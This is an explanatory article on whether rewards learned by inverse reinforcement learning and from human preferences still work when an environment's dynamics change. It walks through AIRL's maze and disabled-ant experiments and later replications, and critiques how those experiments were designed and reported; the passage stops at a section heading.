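# What Experiments on the Transfer of Learned Rewards Can and Cannot Show

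## How a learned reward is tested in a changed environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward rule that captures what they want, so researchers fit the reward function to recordings of people doing the task or to people's judgements about which of two attempts went better. One attraction of a learned reward is that it ought to remain useful in a changed environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual reason, which is that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make learned behaviour useless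 while the goal stays the same.

That argument applies to the true goal, and a learned reward is only an estimate of that goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether the estimate also transfers to a changed environment, and most of them have the same form.

### A robot, a dock and a cupboard

A delivery robot is in a hall with a door on each side. The left door leads to its charging dock and the right door to a cupboard, and the robot stays in whichever room it enters. The *states* are the hall, the dock and the cupboard, and the *actions* are "left" and "right". The *dynamics* T(s'|s,a) give the probability of the next state s' after action a in state s (here every probability is 0 or 1). The owner's reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the dock and 0 for any other. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

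Later rewards are discounted. With a *discount factor* γ of 0.9, a reward t steps away is multiplied by 0.9^t, and the *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards over the whole run. Going left gives a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and going right gives 0, so the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, is to go left.

### Where learned rewards come from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which requires an assumption about how the demonstrator picks actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the formulation that was the most popular at the time. It assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the action's long-run value, so good actions are common and poor ones are rare but possible. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the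 recorded demonstrations are as probable as possible. If the robot's demonstrator goes left nine times in ten, the algorithm infers that going left has a higher value, and it calculates how much higher from the nine-to-one ratio.

Demonstrations need someone who can do the task. Comparisons need only someone who can recognise it done well, and *PrefO2O* (2026) gives this as the reason that they are often easier to collect. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their model of the answers, with r̂ for the learned reward, is

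P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ sum the learned reward over the steps of each clip. The algorithm fits r̂ to make the recorded answers probable, while a policy trains on r̂ and supplies new clips. Only the difference between the two sums affects the prediction, so adding a constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before training on it.

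That free constant is a small case of a general problem. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had already characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because all policies are equally good under it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that the reward remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. Even if the observer knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities in every state, and the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model assumes, two kinds of change to the reward do not affect the behaviour. One is potential shaping (explained next), and the other is moving reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. In theory, comparisons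 of short fragments determine more of the reward and leave only the rewards of impossible transitions unknown.

This is harmless in the source environment, where the reward was learned, because these rewards have the same optimal policies there. But a transition that is impossible in the source environment may be common in the changed environment, called the target environment.

### How a reward can absorb the dynamics

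Potential shaping adds a particular term to a reward r:

r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ assigns any number at all to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the additions cancel along a run. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount. The argument never mentions T, so it holds under every dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from positive rescaling, any other change to the reward can spoil the optimal policy in some environment.

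So far shaping looks like no threat to transfer. The trouble begins when the reward function takes only s and a as inputs, as many learned rewards do. A shaped reward fits into that form only if the expected value of Φ(s') under the source dynamics replaces Φ(s') itself:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

The reward now depends on the original dynamics T. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) pointed out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the dynamics change to T', the added term is no longer shaping. Proper shaping would need the expectation under T'. The frozen reward differs from the properly shaped one by γ(E_T[Φ(s')] − E_T'[Φ(s')]). This difference can vary between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

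The robot example shows how badly a shaped reward can transfer. Let Φ be the best return available from each state: 10 in the dock, 0 in the cupboard and 9 in the hall. In the hall, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left and 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 for going right. In the dock and the cupboard, the shaped reward is 0. A builder then swaps the dock and the cupboard.

| Action in the hall | Frozen learned reward | True return before the swap | True return after the swap |
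|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right | −9 | 0 | 9 |

A new policy trained on the frozen reward goes left, into the cupboard, and earns nothing, because the reward in effect favors going left regardless of where that leads. If the reward had also taken s' as an input, with the same Φ, it would have correctly given −9 for left and 0 for right after the swap. Fu and colleagues show that the simplest version of their method, adversarial IRL, learns the same kind of reward as the frozen one, so the choice of Φ is less contrived than it may look.

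A reward is *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. One way to learn such a reward is to make it depend only on the current state, so that it can't encode where actions led in the source environment. This works if the true reward also depends only on the state and the source dynamics meet certain conditions.

Letting the reward function depend on the next state s' does not fully solve the problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe a slippery gridworld in which the action "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. They construct two rewards that both average 1 for going right and −1 for going left, so no demonstration in this gridworld could distinguish them. Without the slipping, one rewards steps to the right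 and the other rewards steps to the left. They prove that, for the standard models of demonstrators, even a tiny change in the dynamics removes any guarantee about the learned reward.

This worst-case result concerns what the data can guarantee, not what a particular algorithm will tend to learn. It also requires rewards that depend on the next state. However, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which data from one expert is enough for a reward to transfer to slightly changed dynamics, and data from two experts in sufficiently different dynamics is enough for it to transfer to any dynamics. Most experiments use a single source environment, so theory alone rarely settles whether their rewards will transfer.

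### The standard test

Later papers use the same form of test as Fu and colleagues. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) adds wind to a moon lander simulation, and *MAVRL* (2026) strengthens both gravity and wind.

1. Write down a true reward and hide it from the reward-learning algorithm. Train an expert on it to produce demonstrations, or have a program answer comparisons according to it. Fit the learned reward in the source environment.
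2. Freeze the learned reward, so that no new data can correct it.
3. Change the dynamics from T to T'.
4. Retrain: start a new policy from random initial values in the target environment, and let a reinforcement-learning algorithm (the *learner*) train it on the frozen reward alone.
5. Score the new policy with the true reward.

The fourth step is to train a new policy, because the good behaviour of the one that trained alongside the reward proves little about the reward. As McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) explain in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, that policy can do well even when the finished reward cannot train another from scratch. A new policy behaves erratically at first, often in states that the data hardly cover, where the learned reward may be close to arbitrary.

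Two numbers summarise the outcome. Write J(r,T) for the true return of the policy that the learner produces when it trains on reward r under dynamics T. With r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one,

retraining gap = J(r,T) − J(r̂,T),

transfer gap = J(r,T') − J(r̂,T').

For the robot, the retraining gap is 0 and the transfer gap is 9, so the failure comes from the change of rooms. If both gaps had been 9, the reward would have been useless from the start, and we would have learned nothing about transfer from the swap. A gap can also be negative. Christiano and colleagues got better policies from human feedback than from the true reward on some tasks, and they suggest that the feedback may produce a better-shaped reward, which is easier to learn from. Both gaps therefore measure the reward and the learner together.

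Both terms of the transfer gap have to be measured in the same environment. *MAVRL* sets its score of 100 at the return of a near-optimal policy trained on the true reward before the dynamics change, so a score of 70 in strong wind could mean that the learned reward is faulty or only that the wind lowers the best achievable return. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses a related but stricter measure. It compares exactly optimal policies, so imperfect policy training doesn't affect the measure, and it reports the worst result over a set of dynamics.

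### Wrong rewards that pass, good rewards that fail

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a small example of a wrong reward that passes the test. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. Suppose the user's values for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned values are 2, 0 and 1. An agent retrained on the learned reward goes to A, so the retraining gap is 0. If the road to A is made longer or a wall is put across it, the transfer gap is also 0, as long as heading for A remains the best plan under both rewards. If A is closed off, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state, and the transfer gap is 1, the largest that the remaining states allow.

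This is a *false positive*. The learned reward was wrong all along, and only a change that forces a choice between B and C can expose the error. A bigger change does not necessarily help.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the true reward for an expert's moves in a small gridworld, where the agent receives 1 for covering a goal block. The network instead learned to output 1 if no goal block is visible anywhere after the move, and 0 otherwise. With one goal the two rules agree, because an agent on the goal hides it. Michaud and colleagues then added a second goal block. The outputs were now badly wrong, close to 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Yet new policies trained on them achieved almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still produced a higher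 output than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that this learned reward would fail completely if the gridworld contained an object that deleted the goal blocks when touched, because the agent would head straight for that object.

The opposite error, a *false negative*, occurs when the learned reward is good but the learner fails to optimise it. For example, if the learner must take five hundred correct steps before receiving any reward, it may never receive one. Training on the true reward in the target environment will often reveal this problem, because that run fails too.

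Problems with a learned reward's scale are harder to detect. Multiplying a reward by ten does not change the optimal policy, but it can strongly affect a learner such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. If two actions differ in value by 1 and the bonus has weight 1, the ideal policy for that learner takes the better action 73% of the time. Dividing the reward by ten lowers this to about 52%, and multiplying it by ten raises it above 99.99%. If the learned reward was merely too small, a run on the true reward at its natural scale would not reveal this.

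The length of training also matters, because longer training can make the score worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes new policies trained on corrected rewards in several simulated tasks. In a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for far more steps than the procedure had used while correcting the reward, so the problem would not have shown up in a short run. Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC distance, which compares two rewards directly, partly because scores from trained policies can make a reward look better or worse than it is.

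### Questions for each experiment

- Who chose the change in dynamics, and how large is it? Researchers who know their method's strengths can pick a change that suits it without any bad faith. *Policy transfer*, which means running the old policy unchanged in the target environment, gives a rough idea of size. If the old policy still does well, the change tested very little.

- How many independent runs were there? Results vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run, and they vary at two stages, when the reward is learned and when the new policy trains on it. Ten policies trained on a single learned reward say a lot about that reward and not much about the method that produced it.

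- Which learner did the retraining, for how many steps, and at what reward scale? If the learner or the scale differs between the two terms of a gap, the gap no longer isolates the reward.

- Which controls did the experimenters run? Without retraining in the source environment, a reward that never worked looks like one that failed to transfer. Without training on the true reward in the target environment, nobody knows what score was attainable.

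- Does the change resemble one met in use? Skalse and colleagues name the common case of learning in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real machine. Villin and colleagues mention the mass and friction of the objects a robot handles, and the condition of the road in a driving simulator. Changes like these tend to be modest and to come several at a time, and a reward that survives one moved wall may or may not survive them.

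## The 2017 maze and ant experiments that set the standard test

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change. They tested it on small random problems, on a maze whose wall moves, and on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that loses the use of two legs. Other researchers soon adopted the maze and the ant, and *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used both within a year.

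AIRL developed from an older imitation method that keeps no reward, and the experiments use that method as their main control.

### Imitation that leaves no reward behind

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to copy an expert should learn a reward first. Many IRL algorithms have to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the reward, and the finished reward still doesn't specify which actions to take. Ho and Ermon proved that if nothing restricts the learned reward, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with the same *occupancy measure* as the expert's, meaning that it takes each action in each state with the same discounted frequency. Their method, GAIL, skips learning a reward and trains the policy to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

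GAIL trains two networks against each other. A classifier, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL updates the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update, so noisy estimates do less damage. On simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations.

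Like a reward function, GAIL's discriminator scores every action and gives expert-like ones better scores, but these scores are informative only while the policy still differs from the expert. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every state-action pair, and Fu and colleagues point out that a new policy can learn nothing from that. Because GAIL produces a policy but no reward that can be used for retraining, they use it for the policy-transfer control.

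### How AIRL keeps the reward

AIRL gives the discriminator a special form, so that a reward remains when the contest is over:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here D is the estimated probability that the expert took the action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes it. Since π is already known, the algorithm only has to learn f. The algorithm then trains the policy on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

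The delivery robot's demonstrator goes left nine times in ten. If f has already settled at log 0.9 for left and log 0.1 for right, a new policy that picks each door half the time gets a D of 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for left and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for right. Its rewards are 0.59 and −1.61, so it shifts towards the left. Once it also goes left nine times in ten, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0 for both doors. GAIL would then have no other information about the doors, but AIRL still has f, which is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right.

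Chelsea Finn and colleagues had proposed a discriminator of this form in 2016, but for whole trajectories instead of single steps. Fu and colleagues also implemented that version, under the name GAN-GCL, and found that it learned poorly because estimates from whole trajectories vary so much.

Keeping f is not enough for transfer. At the optimum f equals the expert's *advantage function*, the value of an action relative to the value of the state. That is the kind of reward that misled the robot when the builder swapped its rooms. Fu and colleagues therefore split f in two:

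f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The term g is meant to be the reward, and the other two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. For a robot that always acts optimally, g can be 1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere, while h equals the potential Φ from the earlier example. In the hall, f is then the correct advantage for each door, 0 for left and −9 for right. After training, the experimenter freezes g and discards h. If the rooms swap places, g still rewards the robot for being in the dock.

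The function g must depend on the state alone to enforce this separation between g and h. If g could also take the action as input, it could represent the entire advantage and leave h at zero, and the discriminator would classify just as well. A g that depends only on the state has the same value for left and right in the hall, so h has to represent the difference between the two doors.

The training procedure is a loop:

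1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train g and h so that D separates the expert's transitions from the policy's.
3. Compute log D − log(1 − D) for the policy's transitions.
4. Improve the policy on that reward, and start again.

Fu and colleagues also had to deal with a kind of forgetting. By the end of training, the learned reward fits the current policy and may no longer correct the mistakes of earlier, worse policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. They reduced this problem by mixing in samples from the previous 20 rounds when training the discriminator. McKinney and colleagues later studied the same difficulty.

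### The theorems and their conditions

Theorem 5.1 of the paper assumes that the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, that IRL finds another state-only reward r'(s) with the same optimal policy in the source environment, and that the source dynamics satisfy a *decomposability condition*. Under these assumptions, r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics and equals r plus a constant.

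Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy in the source environment, in the maximum-entropy setting that AIRL assumes, differ by a shaping term:

r'(s) − r(s) = γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

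The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. Fu and colleagues conclude that Φ must be the same for all states that can follow s. Decomposability means that these groups of successors overlap in a chain that links every state, so Φ is constant everywhere.

The delivery robot's building fails the condition. The hall leads to the dock and the cupboard, so those two have a link, but nothing leads to the hall. The robot spends exactly one step there whatever it does, so demonstrations put no limit on the hall's reward. A learned reward of 5 in the hall, 1 in the dock and 0 in the cupboard produces the right policy, even after the rooms are swapped. But if the right-hand door jams, so that "right" leaves the robot where it is, staying in the hall brings a learned return of 50 and going to the dock only 14, so the robot stays in the hall for ever.

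The proof also has a gap when chance affects the dynamics, because equal expected values of Φ do not imply equal values. Suppose one action leads to room B for certain and another leads to room A or room C with equal probability, and all three rooms lead back to the start after a random wait. These dynamics are decomposable. Suppose also that the learned reward is 1 too high in A and 1 too low in C. The errors cancel on average, so an expert would behave identically under this reward and the true one. But in a building where one action leads to A and the other to C, a new policy will favour A because of these errors.

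Several later works make the same point more generally. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that decomposability is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the reward. Its counterexample is an environment with a single action, where all transitions are possible but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces decomposability with a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities, which excludes the cases where decomposability holds but the reward still can't be identified.

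Theorem 5.2 goes in the other direction, from a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics to the conclusion that it must depend on the state alone. The proof uses a three-state example much like the robot's, in which two actions swap destinations. It works for rewards of the form r'(s,a). Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for r'(s,a,s'), but that version is too strong, because proper potential shaping depends on s' and is still harmless under every dynamics. The practical advice to keep actions out of g still stands.

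Theorem C.1 concerns AIRL itself. If the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists the exact optimum as a fourth requirement, and Gleave and Toyer warn that many key results about AIRL hold only in deterministic environments.

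The experiments meet these requirements to different degrees. The small random problems have a state-only true reward but random transitions, so Theorem C.1 doesn't apply to them. In practice this probably does little harm. To cause trouble, Φ would need to have the same average over next states for all four actions in each of 16 states. That gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and if the random transitions spread over many states, almost certainly only a constant Φ satisfies them all. The maze and the ant run in a physics simulator, where the current state and action determine the next state. Fu and colleagues state that all their environments are decomposable but don't prove it for these two. Nobody can guarantee an exact optimum for neural networks trained on samples, so for the maze and the ant the theorems explain only why the method might work, and readers have to judge from the scores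 whether it did.

### Random problems, a moved wall and two lost legs

The small problems have 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward is 1 for any action taken in state 0, and every run begins in state 1. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to an added constant, while the version whose g also takes the action recovered something close to the advantage function. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and computed new policies by soft value iteration, which plans from the known dynamics without trial and error. The state-only reward gave the same performance as the true reward, while the state-action reward gave a policy only slightly better than random.

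This is the cleanest of the tests, because nobody picked the change by hand and the planner adds no noise. It is also the furthest from practical use, because a random redraw changes where every action leads and 16 states are few enough for a table to store the reward of each one.

In the maze, a point mass has to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The way around the wall is on the left during training but on the right during the test, so an agent that repeats its old route runs into the wall.

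The ant learns to run forwards on four working legs. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020) reports in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the gear ratio, which converts the policy's commands into torque at a joint, is 150 for a working joint and 1 for a disabled one. The disabled legs can still move a little, but they are about 150 times harder to drive. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled ant cannot, so it has to turn and crawl with its hind legs.

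The scores below are true returns, averaged over five runs, and higher is better. TRPO did all the training.

| Method | Inputs of the learned reward | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, run unchanged | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
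| New policy trained on the true reward | none | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The GAN-GCL rows tell us little about transfer. GAN-GCL failed on all but the simplest of the benchmark tasks that Fu and colleagues ran with unchanged dynamics, so its low scores here may only mean that its rewards were poor to begin with. Comparing the two AIRL rows is much more useful because they use the same algorithm with different inputs to g. When those inputs included the action, the learned reward did about as badly in the maze as the old policy, which fits the theory that such a reward favors repeating the old route.

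In the maze, the transfer gap for the state-only reward is 0.37. The old policy scores 21.45 below a policy trained on the true reward, so the learned reward closes 98% of that difference.

On the ant, the transfer gap is 185.2. The learned reward raises the score from −58.8 to 130.3, and the true reward raises it to 315.5, so the learned reward closes about half of the distance. Fu and colleagues introduce their experiments by saying that AIRL's rewards "still produce optimal or near-optimal behavior". That is a fair description of the random problems and the maze, but too generous for the ant, where the policy reached only 41% of the score attainable by the same learner. The ant result supports the weaker but still interesting claim that the learned reward made a crippled robot crawl in roughly the right direction when the copied policy made no progress.

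The disabled ant may be able to score well above 315.5. Arnob trained SAC on the true reward in the same environment and reports an average of 1,089 over ten seeds. The runs may have differed in length, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. If the comparison still holds, TRPO's 315.5 is not the best the disabled ant can do, and training on the state-only reward closes only about a sixth of the gap to SAC's score. In the maze, SAC averaged −7.33 on the true reward, close to TRPO's −8.45, so the choice of learner makes little difference there.

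Fu and colleagues did not retrain a new policy on the frozen reward with the healthy ant, so the loss from retraining alone cannot be subtracted from the disabled ant's 185-point shortfall. Some of that shortfall could have existed before the ant's legs were disabled, because restricting the reward to the state lowered scores in their imitation benchmarks. On the benchmark ant, the policy that trained alongside a state-only reward reached 71% of the expert's score, against 81% when the reward included the action. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the restriction cut the score from 1,839.8 to 891.9. Arnob also remarks that the form of AIRL's reward that imitates best is not the form that transfers best.

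The paper gives averages but no intervals or individual scores, so readers can't tell how much the runs differed. An average of 130.3 could come from five ants that all crawl at a moderate pace, or from two that match the 315.5 achieved with the true reward and three that barely move, scoring about 7. These outcomes are very different for someone who wants to use the method. It is also unclear whether the five runs involve five separately learned rewards or five policies trained on one.

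### What else could have passed

Fu, Luo and Levine defend their choice of tests on the project's website. Researchers usually evaluated IRL by training on the learned reward in the original environment, which they compare to testing on the training set. Anyone who moves a robot from a laboratory to a home also needs to know whether the reward works in the new environment. A real strength of the design is that both changes make the old behaviour useless, as the policy-transfer scores confirm.

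But a change that forces new behaviour can still produce a false positive. For example, a learned reward might increase with distance from the start, in a maze where the goal is as far from the start as possible. In the original maze, an agent following this reward goes round the left of the wall to the goal, just as it would under the true reward. With the wall moved, it goes round the right to the same place. Its score would be excellent even though the learned reward is wrong. If there were a hole in the outer wall behind the goal, the agent would run through it and keep going.

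Fu and colleagues have better evidence against this mistake than the score. They plotted a learned reward over the floor of the maze and found little shaping in it, whereas a reward for distance from the start would form rings around the starting point. On the website, they also say that the reward works "no matter where the wall is placed". That is an inference from the plot, since the experiment tested only one new wall position. A later repetition of the maze test directly measured the error in the learned rewards.

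The paper has no such plot for the ant, whose task suits the method unusually well. The state of a simulated robot normally includes its velocities, so a reward for running forwards is close to a reward for one of the state variables. For these control tasks Fu and colleagues also made g a *linear* function, a weighted sum of its inputs, and used the flexible neural network for h. A weighted sum can roughly express "go forwards", but it is a poor form for most things people want from robots. A true reward with a large penalty for effort, for instance, depends on the action, so g could represent it only indirectly. Fu and colleagues chose their settings by grid search and do not state which scores they used to guide it. If they used any scores from the disabled ant, the test was easier than it looks.

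One good example is enough to show that a learned reward can transfer where a copied policy fails, and these experiments provide that. They don't establish how often this happens, because each control task has only one target environment, which the method's designers chose. Even if they had drawn the two changes at random from a large collection, and even if the ant counts as a full success, two successes out of two would be compatible at the usual 95% level with a method that fails on three quarters of the collection.

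The ant result in particular may not be robust. *f-IRL* (2020) reports running AIRL on the disabled ant without matching the published score. Arnob built a variant of AIRL around SAC and found that it solved the moved-wall maze, with large differences between runs, but failed on the disabled ant. These results don't cleanly test the learned reward, because Arnob continued training the old policy instead of starting a new one, and a policy that already strongly favors certain actions explores little. Arnob also suggests that crawling may have been easy to learn in the original test because Fu and colleagues made two legs smaller and the other two larger. They tried only one set of leg sizes, so checking this explanation would require testing others.

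## The ant test in later papers: copied baselines and few random seeds

The disabled ant became a standard demonstration for new reward-learning methods, but most of the later papers did not repeat the 2017 experiment. Qureshi, Boots and Yip used the ant to test their method, EAIRL, in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020) changed the length of its legs in *oIRL*. Ni and colleagues used the original injury in *f-IRL*. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) changed gravity instead of the legs to test their method, DARL, in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*.

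| Method | Change to the ant | Policy on the changed ant | Learner | Runs | AIRL scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAIRL | front two legs disabled | new | "standard RL" (TRPO for the true reward) | 5 | own runs |
| oIRL | all legs doubled in length, or one leg shortened | old, unchanged | PPO with sub-policies | 100 | own runs |
| f-IRL | two legs disabled and shrunk | new | SAC | not stated | copied from 2017 |
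| DARL | gravity, later joint damping too | new | PPO | at least 3 | own runs |

### A repetition with error bars

Qureshi and colleagues ran AIRL themselves, using the settings Fu and colleagues suggest. They reported a standard deviation over five trials for every score.

| Reward used for training | Score in 2017 | Score in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state and action | −41.4 | 46.1 ± 14.4 |
| AIRL, state only | 130.3 | 175.5 ± 27.3 |
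| EAIRL, state and action | – | 348.4 ± 43.2 |
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 ± 14.4 |

In both papers, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scores 41% of what a policy trained on the true reward does. So the 2017 ant result was probably not a fluke, and the modest reading of it holds up.

The two figures in the last row come from training on the true reward, which involves no reward learning, so they should agree apart from chance. They are 117 points apart, and the standard deviation reported in 2018 was only 14. The set-ups probably differ, and one known difference is that Qureshi and colleagues collected 20,000 steps of experience for each TRPO update, while Fu and colleagues collected 10,000. Whatever the cause, comparing scores on this ant between papers means little.

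EAIRL trains AIRL's potential h separately to estimate *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly the agent's actions in a state influence what happens next. It also adds a penalty meant to stop the policy from settling too early on a narrow copy of the expert. The learned reward takes the action as an input, against the advice of Fu and colleagues, yet it reached 81% of the true-reward score, an odd result that deserved more attention than it later got. Qureshi and colleagues attribute AIRL's lower score to its reward leaving out the action. The true reward penalises large torques, which a state-only reward can't do, and their AIRL-trained ant moved so aggressively that it sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

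There is no obvious theoretical reason for EAIRL's learned reward to transfer. If training ended at the same kind of optimum as AIRL's, the reward would equal the advantage function minus a shaping term for empowerment, and would still depend on the source dynamics. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the penalty on the policy. They may be right, but another group would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on that explanation.

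### Longer legs, heavier gravity and new pairs of injuries

Venuto and colleagues divided the policy into *options*, sub-policies that each run for a while before another takes over, and gave each option its own reward. They describe these rewards as disentangled, but they never trained a new policy on them for the altered ants. They only ran the finished policy unchanged, which is the control for a reward-transfer experiment and doesn't test whether the rewards transfer.

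On the ant with a shortened leg, AIRL's copied policy scored 134.3 and the best oIRL policy scored 167.1, against 335.4 for PPO trained on the true reward. AIRL's score is 40% of PPO's, almost exactly the percentage that AIRL's *reward* achieved on the ant with two disabled legs, so someone comparing percentages across papers could easily confuse the two results. When all the legs were twice as long, no copied policy scored above 4.7, while training on the true reward gave 142.9.

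These are averages over 100 runs, far more than in the other papers, but they come with no measure of spread. It is also unclear whether the runs are of 100 trained policies or 100 attempts by the same one. If they are attempts by one policy, the average measures that policy precisely but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

Luo and colleagues did train new policies on frozen rewards. They drew 20 strengths of gravity at random between 5.3 and 18.0 (the Earth's is 9.8) and picked one for each attempt. Their reward takes the action as an input, but only after encoders have processed the state and the action separately. The encoders learn to discard information that would help predict the next state, so that the reward absorbs less of the dynamics. DARL also averages the rewards from about 100 discriminators saved during training, to counter the forgetting seen in AIRL.

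When only gravity changed, policies trained on this reward performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Luo and colleagues also measured how often the learned and true returns moved in the same direction from one policy update to the next. On the ant, the two returns did so 91% of the time for DARL and 57% for state-only AIRL, the latter not much better than chance.

The appendix reports a worse result for DARL. When Luo and colleagues changed the damping of the joints as well as gravity, the old GAIL policy did much better on the ant than a new policy trained on DARL's reward, the reverse of the 2017 finding. On the unchanged ant, DARL's reward had trained new policies to the expert's level, so the retraining gap was close to zero and the change in dynamics probably caused the drop in performance. Luo and colleagues suspect that the ant has too many state and action variables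 for the encoders to remove the dynamics. This result is more informative than most of the successes because it comes with both controls.

DARL also needs tuning, because its performance depends heavily on the weight given to discarding dynamics information. That weight ranges from 0.0003 for two of the robots to 1.0 for the ant, and a user with no true reward to check against would have trouble setting it.

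More recent work uses several ants with different legs disabled. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) learn one reward from demonstrations in two or more versions of an environment, then use it to train an agent in another version. According to Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, their source ants have legs 0 and 3 or legs 1 and 2 disabled, and their target ants have legs 1 and 3 or legs 0 and 2 disabled.

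Using two sources improves on the 2017 design, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for arbitrary dynamics requires two experts in sufficiently different environments. But every leg is already disabled in one of the source ants, so the targets only disable the same legs in new pairs. The listed scores are about 2,900 and 3,200 on the targets and 2,900 and 2,700 on the sources, which suggests that the targets are no harder. All four are roughly ten times the 2017 score for the true reward, so the ant or its scoring must be quite different.

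*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) varies the goal as well as the dynamics. Each target combines dynamics and a goal that both appear in the source data, but never together. The method reached 93% of the expert's return on the ant. However, it trains the reward and the target policy together rather than freezing the reward first, and it has access to 20% of the states from one expert run in the target environment.

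On the half-cheetah, the method reached 95% of the expert's return with 20% of those target states, 53% with 10%, 27% with 5% and 4% with none. The three rival methods also scored close to zero without target states. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without any target data is outside the scope of their work, so the 93% is not evidence that a frozen reward would have worked.

### Where the numbers in the f-IRL table come from

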